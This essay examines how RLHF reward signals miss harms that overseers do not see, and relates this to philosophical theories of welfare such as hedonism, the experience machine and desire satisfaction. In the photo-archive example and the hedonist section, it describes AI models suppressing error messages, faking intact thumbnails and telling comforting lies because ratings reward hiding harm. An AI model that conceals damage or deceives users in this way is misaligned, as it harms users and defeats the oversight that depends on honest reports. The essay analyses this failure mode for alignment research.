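# Harms the overseer never notices, and the theory of welfare behind reward signals

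## What a reward signal records and which harms it misses

A reward signal is the number that training pushes an AI system to increase. For chatbots and other systems that work for people, much of that number comes from human ratings. The overseer, the person or system that supplies the ratings, can rate only what they see, feel or hear about. Harm they miss doesn't lower the reward, so a system can sometimes score better by hiding a harm than by admitting it.

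Some hidden harms are discovered later, or fall on people who were never asked for a rating. Others never affect anyone's experience, and philosophers disagree about whether those are harms because they disagree about welfare (or well-being), meaning how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Anyone who designs a reward signal takes a position in this disagreement, often without noticing.

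### How ratings become a reward

The usual way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form in experiments with simulated robots and Atari games. First, contractors acting as overseers watched pairs of video clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the one they preferred, usually within five seconds. They could also call the clips equal or say that they could not compare them. The researchers left the pairs that could not be compared out of the data. Second, the researchers fitted a reward model, a learned function that predicts which behaviour the overseer would rate higher. Third, they trained the system to score well on the reward model. About an hour of the overseers' time was enough to teach a simulated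 robot a backflip. The overseers judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest.

The steps are the same for language models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a person compares two answers to the same prompt, the reward model (typically a language model with an extra output) returns a single number, and the developers then train the chatbot to raise that number. RLHF is now one part of a longer process in which models also imitate sample answers and are rewarded for correct answers when a computer can check them. Human feedback still has a central role, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

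The reward model depends on an assumption about how people choose. In the version that Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, use, it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (G(A) − G(B)))

A and B are two complete behaviours, and P is the probability that the overseer picks A. G is the return, the total reward that a behaviour earns over all its steps. The positive number β measures how closely choices follow the difference in return. When β is near zero, the overseer chooses almost at random, and when it is high, they almost always pick the behaviour with the higher return. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. With β set to 1, A has a 50% chance of being picked if the returns are equal, 73% if its return is one point higher, and 95% if it is three points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where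 the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

To fit a reward model, the training procedure takes the known choices and looks for the scores that make them most likely. Only the differences between scores affect the formula's predictions, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them. If both behaviours do the same damage, the damage therefore cancels out of the comparison, even when the overseer sees it. Lambert makes the related point about language models that the preferred answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

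If overseers see everything, enough comparisons determine the return G up to a constant, and that suffices to find the best behaviour. Lang and colleagues study overseers who see only part of what is actually the case. They call what is actually the case the state, and the part the overseer sees the observation. Such an overseer can only estimate the return, and the estimate replaces G in the formula. Anything that raises the estimate then raises the reward, whether or not it improves the state.

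Ordinary carelessness is a milder problem. Christiano and colleagues allowed for it by assuming a 10% chance that the overseer answers at random. This handles errors in both directions, but not those caused by a fact that no overseer could have seen, because then all overseers err the same way.

### Four things a rating may measure

"The feedback" can refer to any of four things: what happened to the user, what she felt, what she reported, and what the overseer scored. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for the cheapest decent hotel near a conference, and it books a room that costs more than an equally good one next door. She loses a little money but never hears about the other hotel, and she spends two mildly pleasant nights. At checkout she ticks "excellent" on a form on her phone to get rid of it. Later a contractor compares the transcript of her request with another transcript and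 prefers the other one because it is shorter, so the overseer scores hers as the worse of the two.

Sharma and colleagues found evidence of a gap between what happens to people and how they feel about it. They examined more than 500,000 interactions with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average in conversations where an automated classifier found signs that they had taken on a false belief because of the chatbot's answers. They also did so in conversations where they handed the chatbot a value judgement or a personal decision. The rate was well below average where the classifier found signs that users had ended up with a judgement or an action out of line with their own values, and those signs often included regret. People have to notice a harm to regret it, and someone who has just acquired a false belief doesn't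 know that it is false.

This is about what one would expect if ratings depend on the harm users notice. It is not a clean test, though, because users chose whether to rate, the classifier makes mistakes, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts written to invite bad behaviour, it still sometimes preferred the answer more likely to distort the user's beliefs or take over the user's decisions.

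People will answer a question even when they have nothing to report, so what they report can differ from what they feel. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research to make this point. In one classic study, people who answered the same political questions months apart gave close to random answers on several of them. Some respondents answer because they want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, so a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people can reliably tell a clearly good answer from a clearly bad one, but they worry about value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is harmful.

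More information is lost when developers turn raters' reports into a score. Lambert describes rating forms with eight grades of preference, from "A is far better" to "B is far better", which developers then reduce to a choice of A or B before training, so the training data no longer distinguishes a slight preference from a strong one. Developers also decide whose answers to keep. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These changes don't show which verdict was right, but a score that depends this much on the choice of raters is a poor guide to what any particular person felt.

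The rater's condition may also affect the score. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to stressful work could shift what raters reward. Random shifts would average out as the data grew, but if shared working conditions pushed most raters in one direction, the average would move too and the reward model would learn the shift. The statistical point is sound, but the paper offers a plan for testing the idea and no measurements, so it remains a hypothesis.

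Even with perfect measurement, someone must choose what to measure. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things an AI system might serve: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if informed and rational, their interests or well-being, and moral values. A click on one of two answers is closest to a revealed preference. Gabriel objects to stopping at revealed preferences because people often prefer things that are bad for them, for instance through ignorance or addiction, and because people who have had little may learn to want less. High ratings from such people would be sincere but misleading about how their lives are going.

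### Delayed, third-party and unfelt harms

An unnoticed harm is any harm that the overseer does not register when rating. There are three kinds, and they call for different responses.

A delayed harm is one that the overseer feels only after giving the rating, and may never trace to the system. For example, an assistant recommends a cheap descaler for a coffee machine. The machine runs well that week, and the owner rates the advice highly. Eight months later the seals fail because of the descaler, but she blames the manufacturer.

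*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter users. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their sessions and found the conversations more helpful than the other chatbot groups did. Yet over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social contacts than the neutral group, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, the measure was exploratory, and the two groups spent about the same time with other people. Still, a developer who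 collected only the session ratings would have missed this difference and counted the sycophantic chatbot as a success.

A third-party harm falls on someone whose ratings nobody collects. If a navigation app saves a driver four minutes by sending her down a quiet residential street, she rates the trip but the residents don't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on a similar harm in personal quarrels. About 800 people read an AI system's response to a made-up quarrel, and another 800 discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. In both experiments, participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. After sycophantic responses, they were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% for the made-up quarrels and 10% for the real ones. The other party to the quarrel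 did not rate the responses, and the sycophantic ones were less likely to mention that person.

These experiments measured intentions, so the harm to the other party is inferred, though the inference is fairly safe. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and also finds that people became less willing to make amends.

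An unfelt harm is a loss that never affects anyone's experience. For example, a walker wants to know the name of a flower, and an assistant tells her the wrong one. She uses it happily for the rest of her life, and nobody ever corrects her.

Delayed and third-party harms are mainly a practical problem. Somebody does eventually suffer, but the designer has asked too early or asked the wrong person. Every major theory of welfare can count that suffering as a harm, but the theories disagree about whether the walker was harmed at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides them into the three standard kinds. Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in the satisfaction of a person's desires. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a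 person, and not merely because they are pleasant or wanted.

So a hedonist would say the walker lost nothing. A desire theorist would say she wanted the right name and did not get it. An objective-list theorist who puts knowledge on the list would count a loss even if she had barely cared. Some non-hedonists would agree with the hedonist about a mistake that makes no difference to anyone's conscious life. They think conscious states can be valuable for reasons other than pleasure, but they accept the experience requirement, the claim that nothing is good or bad for a person unless it affects their experience.

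### The family photo archive

These problems can occur together. For example, an assistant is asked to move a family's photo archive to a new drive. Before it starts, it can choose whether to log any error messages or discard them. The owner rates the assistant after reading the log, without opening the photos.

| What the assistant does | The state | What the owner sees in the log |
|---|---|---|
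| Moves the archive successfully | All photos intact on the new drive | A message that the move succeeded |
| Corrupts some photos and reports it | Some photos damaged | An error message |
| Corrupts some photos and suppresses the error | Some photos damaged | Nothing about the archive |
| Does not attempt the job | All photos intact on the old drive | Nothing about the archive |

The case follows an example from Lang and colleagues, in which an AI agent installs graphics software and can discard the error messages from a failed installation. In both versions, the problem arises when the log shows no errors. The owner cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never began the job, so her rating depends on which she thinks is more likely. If she thinks the assistant probably left the archive alone, she may rate a log with no errors above one that reports a failure, and training will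 then favour the assistant that discards its error messages.

The kind of harm the suppressed failure does depends on what happens after the rating. The owner may open the wedding album in ten years and find half of it unreadable. The harm is then delayed, and she will probably blame the drive. Or the harm may fall on a cousin who looks for the photos but never rated anything. If nobody ever opens the damaged files, a hedonist would say that the corruption harmed no one, while a desire theorist could reply that the owner wanted the archive kept whole and it was not. Even the hedonist has a reason to want the error message in the log, since nobody knows on the day of the rating which photos someone will later want to see.

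## Aiming the reward at how people feel (hedonism)

The most direct choice is to aim the reward at how people feel. The reward should rise when people enjoy themselves and fall when they suffer, and everything else in their lives counts only through its effect on those feelings. Philosophers call the theory behind this choice prudential hedonism, where "prudential" means about what is good for a particular person. It differs from psychological hedonism, the claim that people always pursue their own pleasure, which could be false even if pleasure were the only thing good for them.

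Jeremy Bentham's version of hedonism is the simplest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the value of an experience in this version depends on its intensity and duration. Ten minutes of toothache at intensity 6 is then exactly as bad as an hour at intensity 1.

Hedonists can still care about money, health and knowledge. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood separates what is basically good for a person from what is good only because of something it leads to, and he tells them apart by imagining the thing without its usual effects. If someone wins the lottery and at once loses every penny in a foolish investment, the win seems to have done her no good. Hedonists think only pleasure would still be good for a person without its effects. A hedonist reward would still penalise an assistant that lost someone's savings, because of the worry and hardship that follow.

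Hedonism appeals to anyone who works with ratings because people can usually say something about how they feel. And if welfare consists only of how people feel, much of what the overseer cannot see does not matter.

### The experience machine

The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they want. They float in a tank with electrodes on their brains, and it seems to them that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, users forget having entered, so they don't know the experience is artificial, which might otherwise spoil it. Other people can have machines too, so nobody has to stay out to help them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

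If hedonism is true, the experience machine offers the best life available, and people who understand the offer and think only of their own good should want it. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and he took this to show that something besides experience matters to us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this can't be a strict proof, because what most people value may not be what is good for them. It treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, where the best explanation of why people care about living in reality may be that it is good for them.

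Nozick's experience machine is an objection to more than hedonism. Older objections mostly held that pleasure is not the only valuable kind of experience. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, recalls the story that Sigmund Freud, in his last illness, preferred thinking in torment to taking painkillers that dulled his mind. Someone who approves of Freud's choice may reject hedonism but still value only experiences, since thinking is an experience too. Hawkins uses the name experientialism for any theory on which only mental states are good or bad in themselves for a person. Nozick's objection applies to all such theories, because the machine could supply clear thinking as easily as pleasure.

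To reject experientialism, one only has to deny that Nozick's experience machine offers the *best* life. People often take Nozick to mean that nobody should ever plug in, but as Hawkins notes, a non-hedonist can still recommend the machine to someone whose real life is nothing but misery.

### The deceived spouse and the deceived businessman

Examples of ordinary deception make the same point without science fiction. The philosopher L. W. Sumner describes someone who is happy in a relationship and doesn't know that her partner is unfaithful. Shelly Kagan compares two businessmen who have exactly the same experiences. The first man's family love him and his colleagues respect him, while everyone around the second man is pretending, for personal gain. The two men feel the same pleasure, so a hedonist has to say that their lives go equally well, but most readers think the first man is better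 off.

A hedonist seems committed to saying that betrayal is bad for the victim because finding out is painful. Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970) suggests it is more natural to say that finding out is painful because betrayal is bad. If he is right, the betrayal was bad before the victim found out, and it would have been bad if she never had.

A hedonist can agree with Nagel that finding out about a betrayal hurts because the betrayal was bad, yet deny that the betrayal itself harmed the victim. It may have been bad in the sense of morally wrong. Heathwood insists that moral goodness and welfare don't always go together, and the same seems true of wrongs and harms. Suppose a man throws a brick at a woman's head from behind and misses, and she hears about it years later. She has every reason to be angry, though the brick did nothing to her. An unfaithful husband might likewise wrong his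 wife without making her life any worse for her.

This reply is good, but it only works when someone has done wrong. Imagine an amateur astronomer who dies happy, believing she discovered a comet. In fact someone else saw it first, and she got the credit through an honest clerical error. Nobody wronged her, so anyone who still thinks her life went less well than a real discoverer's cannot be reacting to a moral wrong. But if her case seems less clear than that of the unfaithful husband, moral disapproval probably influenced our judgment of the husband's case.

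Fanciullo, in *Do Fitting Emotions Tell Us Anything About Well-Being?*, offers hedonists another reply. In a case from Tobias Fuchs, Jess and Ingrid both believe they have loving marriages, and only Ingrid's husband is cheating. Fuchs argues that compassion for Ingrid is fitting, and that compassion is fitting only if its object is badly off in some way. Fanciullo answers that compassion may seem fitting without being so, just as a dog may seem dangerous and turn out to be harmless. To know whether compassion for Ingrid is fitting, we would already have to know whether the deception made her worse off.

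He also suggests that we pity Ingrid because of the misery she is likely to feel when she finds out. He tests this with a version in which the marriage is unhappy and the news would come as a relief. She seems much less pitiable, although her husband deceives her just as much. This doesn't favour hedonism as clearly as Fanciullo thinks. An Ingrid who would welcome the news presumably no longer minds much whether her husband is faithful, so a desire theorist would also expect our compassion to fade.

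### Rejecting hedonism while keeping the experience requirement

Someone who gives up hedonism because of these cases might still hesitate to count a harm that never reaches anybody's mind. Hawkins shows that this position is consistent, because one can reject experientialism and keep the experience requirement, on which a thing must enter a person's experience to affect her welfare. (Some philosophers use the phrase for the weaker idea that a good life must include good experiences. Hawkins recommends keeping it for the stronger claim.)

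Every experientialist accepts the requirement, but others can too, including some objective-list theorists. Hawkins describes, but does not defend, the conditional value thesis, which says that facts about the world are good or bad for a person, but only if she knows about them. On this view, the affair doesn't harm the wife while it stays secret. Once she finds out, the affair itself is bad for her, in addition to the distress. If a pill could remove her distress, a hedonist would say the harm was gone, while a defender of the conditional value thesis would say the affair was still bad for her.

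Whether unfelt harms count therefore depends on the experience requirement, which the arguments against hedonism do not settle. A developer could decide that welfare consists of more than pleasure and pain and still leave the misnamed flower out of the reward.

### Why people refuse the machine

People may turn the machine down for reasons that have nothing to do with their own welfare. Hawkins would refuse it because she would never learn what happens to the people she loves, and she would want to know this whether or not the knowledge was good for her. Some of the philosophers Guido Löhr surveyed in 2018 said they could not ignore a husband and son, or other dependents, even though Nozick had told readers to set such duties aside. Hawkins points out that we can't pick out the self-interested refusals without already having a theory of what is in a person's interest.

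Other people don't trust the machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports a survey of students in which 84% preferred reality when they read Nozick's original offer. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction.

Others may have status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard tested for this by asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that each version of the story was given to only 24 students. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% wanted to leave when they were told nothing about their real lives, and 13% when they were told that they were really in a maximum-security prison.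 Even when they were told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, only 50% wanted to leave.

De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they know, whether or not it is real. But Weijers points out that anyone who leaves the machine also loses every relationship she remembers, and it isn't irrational to mind that. In his own survey, he asked students about Boris, a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine, and must now choose one for good. About 55% said that the machine would be best for him. Weijers later broke down the gap of roughly 40 percentage points between this result and the answers to Nozick's version. Removing distractions from the wording accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and Boris's divided past for 12.

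When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill in 2018, the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two results may not be comparable, because the pill changes how people feel but leaves them in touch with the real world. In his 2018 surveys of Americans recruited online, Weijers found that many more people would accept the machine if their family and friends were already in machines of their own.

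| Survey | Situation | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| Weijers (2013) | Boris, with a divided past and more pleasure in the machine | 55% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Already in a machine, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Already in a machine, real life in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Already in a machine, real life rich in Monaco | 50% |
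| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | A machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | A pill | 53% |
| Weijers (2018) | A machine for one person, 140 respondents | 42% |
| Weijers (2018) | The same, after family and friends have entered theirs, 101 respondents | 68% |

Answers range from 16% to 87%, so nobody should base a theory of welfare on the reaction to one wording. The high figures don't show that hedonism is right either. Rowland (2017) observes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the machine promised Boris far more pleasure than reality did, so even someone who thinks reality is good for people would send him into the machine if they thought a large amount of pleasure was better still.

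### Two lives that feel the same

Lin (2016), in *How To Use the Experience Machine*, recommends that philosophers compare the welfare of two lives with identical experiences instead of asking who would plug in. Hawkins makes this comparison with twins, in an example adapted from Roger Crisp. Molly lives happily in the real world until she is a hundred. Scientists put Polly into a machine at birth, and she has the same experiences as Molly, moment for moment. Neither twin makes a choice, so status quo bias and fear of the machine breaking down have little influence on our judgment. If Molly's life is better for her than Polly's is for Polly, then hedonism and every other form of experientialism are false.

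Rowland asked 81 people online a similar question, using a new version of the Boris story in which both lives would be equally long and equally happy. Seventy-three said the real life would be best for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The form had no box for "equally good", which is the answer a hedonist would want to give. Rowland replies that respondents also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A harder objection is what Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the *Freebie Problem*. Boris gives up nothing by having the real life, so even someone who is 95% sure of hedonism should pick it in case hedonism is wrong. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some chance of mattering, but little about how much they would give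 up for it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgement also affects the answers, since only a real life can do some good in the world.

Lin concludes that the experience machine gives some reason to reject hedonism but does not refute it. That seems right. Comparing lives that feel identical removes most of the distortions that critics found in Nozick's version, but it still depends on a judgement that a convinced hedonist need not share.

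People who do think Polly is worse off may have different reasons. Hawkins imagines that both twins want to visit Japan. Molly goes, but Polly only seems to. Polly may be worse off because she never got there, or because she is so wrong about her own life. The difference matters when an assistant has damaged something and must decide whether to admit it. Telling the truth repairs the harm if the harm is ignorance, but doesn't by itself repair it if the harm is the damage.

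*What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, a study by Arrieta Zefferino, asked people to choose on behalf of someone whose beliefs differed from the facts. For 42% of participants, that person's welfare did not depend on beliefs. Another 22% went by beliefs alone, and 29% cared about both. Philosophers lean the same way. In the *Survey Results* of the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 77% of the 1,642 who answered the question about the experience machine would not enter it, and 13% would. Bourget and Chalmers, in *Editors' thoughts*, concede that they perhaps should have asked whether entering is rational, which is closer to the point at issue. Asked about welfare directly, 53% of 967 philosophers accepted or leaned towards an objective list, 19% towards desire satisfaction, and 13% towards hedonism or experientialism. They could accept more than one answer, and a quarter gave some other reply. A developer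 who rewards feelings alone is therefore siding with a small minority of philosophers. However, textbooks have presented the machine as a refutation of hedonism for decades, so some of the majority may just be repeating what they learned.

### What a hedonist reward would count

A hedonist target is much broader than a rating at the end of a session because it includes every harm that someone feels, though it excludes harms that no one feels. Delayed and third-party harms, such as the broken coffee machine and the traffic on the residents' street, count when someone feels them, according to how bad they feel.

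The treatment of concealment is less comfortable. Suppose that an assistant has ruined part of a photo archive beyond repair. If it tells the owner, she feels bad now. If it hides the damage, she is spared this but may find out later, when the shock will be worse. Leaving everyone else's feelings aside, hiding the damage is better by a hedonist's count whenever

distress spared now > probability of later discovery × distress at discovery

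Suppose that telling the owner the truth would cause her 2 units of distress today, and that discovering it later would cause her 20. If she has a 30% chance of finding out, the expected distress from hiding it is 6 units, so on this view the assistant should tell her. If the chance is 5%, the expected distress is 1 unit, and the assistant should keep quiet. But the assistant can lower that chance by replacing the thumbnails so that the album looks intact, or by steering her away from opening it. A reward that tracked her feelings perfectly would still reinforce hiding things well.

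### Felt and remembered pain

No developer can record a person's feelings at every moment, so the reward would come from what people say afterwards. Memory distorts these reports in a consistent direction. In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman (1996) asked 154 people to rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. Afterwards the patients judged the total pain. Their judgements followed the pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes. The length of the procedure had almost no effect, even though it ranged from a few minutes to more than an hour.

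Kahneman called this pattern the peak-end rule. Suppose the pain in one procedure is rated 3, 6 and 8 over three minutes, and the pain in a longer one is rated 3, 6, 8, 4 and 2 over five. The longer procedure adds two minutes of pain, so the total rises from 17 to 23. But if people remember the average of the worst minute and the last, the remembered pain falls from 8 to 5.

Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested this in *Memories of Colonoscopy*, a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients remembered the whole examination as slightly less unpleasant than the other patients did, 4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale.

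A system trained on such reports would learn the same trick. A customer-service agent could keep an angry caller on the line for five more minutes of mild apology and get a better rating, even though the caller felt more irritation in total. Memories matter somewhat to a hedonist, since people may enjoy or dread them, and fear of a second colonoscopy can keep a patient away from an examination that would save her life. In the trial, the patients with the longer procedure were somewhat more likely to come back for another. But a hedonist adds these later feelings to a total that still includes the extra minutes of pain. A developer who wants to measure felt experience should therefore ask at least a sample of people how they feel during the experience, and check how far their later reports differ.

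### Comforting illusions

A system that maximised felt welfare would seem to have a strong incentive to deceive people whenever it made them feel better. The experience machine is the extreme case. The thumbs-up ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest that users already tend to reward such deception.

Hedonists can first reply that most illusions lead to suffering later. A novelist whose assistant tells her that a weak manuscript is brilliant enjoys a good week, then receives forty rejections that an honest reader could have spared her. False beliefs about health or money usually do more harm. Someone who learns that an assistant lied to her once may also stop trusting it when it offers real comfort, and so may her friends. This loss of trust is a large harm when a system talks to millions of people.

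A subtler answer starts from what philosophers call the paradox of hedonism. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to miss it, because they can't lose themselves in a game or a book while checking how much they are enjoying it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hedonists do best to build on this by saying that people get more pleasure if they value truth and friendship for their own sake, and that this explains why the machine repels us. Rawlette (2010) argues similarly that hedonism may itself justify treating things other than pleasure as ends.

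Applied to training, this suggests rewarding honesty as a fixed rule, with no exception for lies that look pleasant. That is sensible, but it means rewarding something other than how people feel. An AI system that optimises the sum of feelings has no reason to keep the rule when it correctly predicts that breaking it would feel better for everyone. The developer has to reward honesty separately or forbid deception outright. A hedonist can do either without contradiction, because hedonism is a theory of what is good for people and leaves open whether there are other reasons not to lie to them. A developer who isn't certain of hedonism can also apply the freebie problem by choosing the truth wherever it would feel no worse than the illusion, since the truth may be worth something.

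In some cases the truth still feels worse. Suppose a man with a day to live asks an assistant whether his estranged son has replied to his last letter. The son has sent a cruel reply. A kind lie would let the man die in peace, and nobody else would ever know what the assistant told him. A hedonist can say that the lie would wrong him, but not that it would harm him. If the reward measures only how he feels, the assistant will learn to tell the lie.

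## Aiming the reward at what people want (desire satisfaction)

A desire theorist can say that the kind lie harmed the dying man. He wanted to know whether his son had replied, and he died without knowing. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the lie made his life slightly worse, however peaceful he felt.

Heathwood calls the plainest version of the theory simple desire satisfactionism. It holds that every satisfied desire is good for the person who has it, that stronger desires count for more, and that the value of a life is the sum. A desire is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be. If a woman wants her sister's plane to land safely, her desire is satisfied when it lands, whether or not anybody tells her or she feels anything.

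This is why the theory can count unfelt harms. James Griffin gives the example of someone cheated out of an inheritance she never expected. She may never learn of it, but she is still worse off. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood, 2006) counts only what people want for its own sake, a restriction that nearly everyone accepts. Someone who wants to switch on the stereo only to hear music gains nothing if it turns on but plays nothing.

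According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, desire satisfaction theory became popular because of economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to preferences because people's choices could reveal them. Developers who train models on clicks and comparisons have the same reason to like the theory.

### Which desires count

People sometimes want things that would ruin their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a boy who wants to shoot himself to get back at his mother for not letting him go to a nightclub. A theory that counts only present desires seems to recommend that he do it. Desire theorists therefore add up satisfactions over a whole life, but a case from Derek Parfit raises a problem for this approach. A free and plentiful drug gives no pleasure, but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. Someone who takes it for forty years satisfies about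 14,600 strong desires, so the theory may imply that starting is good for them. The usual answer is to give priority to desires about the shape of one's life, such as the desire not to be an addict.

A phone game that creates a desire to check it every morning, and then satisfies that desire, works like Parfit's drug. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, suggests another way to discount such desires. He distinguishes being disposed to pursue something, which is the most a click can show, from being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only genuine attraction matters for welfare.

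Ignorance causes a different problem. An orphan raised in a monastery turns down work as a cook or gardener because he can't imagine life outside. A thirsty hiker drinks from a stream without knowing it contains parasites. Informed-desire theories count what people would want if they knew the facts. In *Well-Being* (1986), Griffin defended a version in which a person forms an informed desire by appreciating what its object is really like.

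Heathwood thinks the hiker's case needs no such change. Quenching her thirst was good for her in itself, but the weeks of cramps and nausea that followed frustrated far more desires than the drink satisfied. Counting only the desires she satisfied at the stream leaves out the ones frustrated later, and a developer who collects ratings too early makes the same mistake.

Desires can also be about things that seem to have nothing to do with the person's life. In Appendix I of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger recovers. If every satisfied desire counts, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. Shelly Kagan gives an even odder example, in which a lover of prime numbers hopes that the number of atoms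 in the universe is prime, and it is.

Parfit suggests counting only desires about one's own life, but this seems to exclude some desires that matter. Heathwood, a fan of Tiger Woods, insists that Woods's victory in the 2019 Masters was good for Heathwood too. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, argues that the restriction also counts desires it shouldn't. He imagines an author living under a repressive regime. A friend smuggles the author's manuscript abroad and it is a great success, but the author never hears about it. The author's desire for success was about his own life, yet anyone who thinks the stranger's recovery did nothing for Parfit should probably also think the manuscript's success did nothing for the author.

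Desires about strangers are a problem for a theory of welfare, but much less of one for a reward. If a user asks an assistant to pay for a stranger's treatment, the assistant should get no credit for showing the user a forged receipt, because the stranger's welfare depends on the payment even if the user's does not.

### When believing is enough

Heathwood handles the case of the stranger by dropping the requirement that the desired thing actually happen. In his view, a person benefits when she wants something and believes at the same time that she has it, and is harmed when she wants it and believes that she lacks it. Parfit has no belief about the stranger's recovery, so the recovery doesn't benefit him.

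This implies, as hedonism does, that unfelt harm doesn't make someone worse off. If the owner of a corrupted photo archive believes her photos are safe, she is as well off as if they were. Heathwood accepts this, and argues that the best desire theory and the best form of hedonism are the same, because being pleased that something is so just is wanting it to be so and believing that it is. He thinks a deceived life may lack dignity or achievement without being low in welfare. But a system trained with a reward based on his theory would be rewarded for making people believe they have what they want, by any means.

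Forrester calls what such beliefs provide "ersatz well-being". If belief were enough, people who wanted better lives should deceive themselves whenever that was easier than getting what they wanted. He requires that the desire be satisfied and that the person be aware that it is. To defend the second condition, he imagines someone who has everything she wants but is convinced, on misleading evidence, that she has none of it. She is miserable, and it would be strange to call her perfectly well off.

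The main alternative explanation is that people usually want to know whether they got what they wanted, so her ignorance frustrates a further desire. Forrester replies that the prime-number lover would then have one satisfied desire and one frustrated one. That might give him a middling level of welfare, but intuitively he has gained nothing. This reply depends on a subtle intuition about a strange case, and the alternative explanation remains serious.

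| What has to be true for a benefit | The stranger recovers and she never hears | Her photos are damaged and she thinks they are intact | Her photos are intact and she thinks they are damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets anything she wants | Benefit | No benefit | Benefit |
| She gets what she wants in her own life | No benefit | No benefit | Benefit |
| She gets it and is aware of it (Forrester) | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
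| She believes she has it (Heathwood) | No benefit | Benefit | Harm |

The middle column matters most for concealment, and only Heathwood's theory implies that the hidden damage does not reduce her welfare. Training depends only on differences between scores, so a lost benefit of five points lowers a system's reward as much as a harm of five points would. This holds even if we distinguish the absence of something good from the presence of something bad, as Kelley does in *Subjective Theories of Ill-Being*.

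### Rewards over states and rewards over observations

Anyone who rejects Heathwood's version needs a reward that depends on the state. Let s be the state after the assistant has acted, and o what the overseer observes. The developer wants the system to maximise R(s), which is high when the photos are intact. Ratings supply only her expectation of R given what she saw:

rating = E[R(s) | o]

If an intact archive and a damaged one produce the same log, they get the same rating. The owner may care a great deal about the difference, but comparing more logs will never reveal it. A theorem by Lang and colleagues describes what a system trained on such ratings will learn to do.

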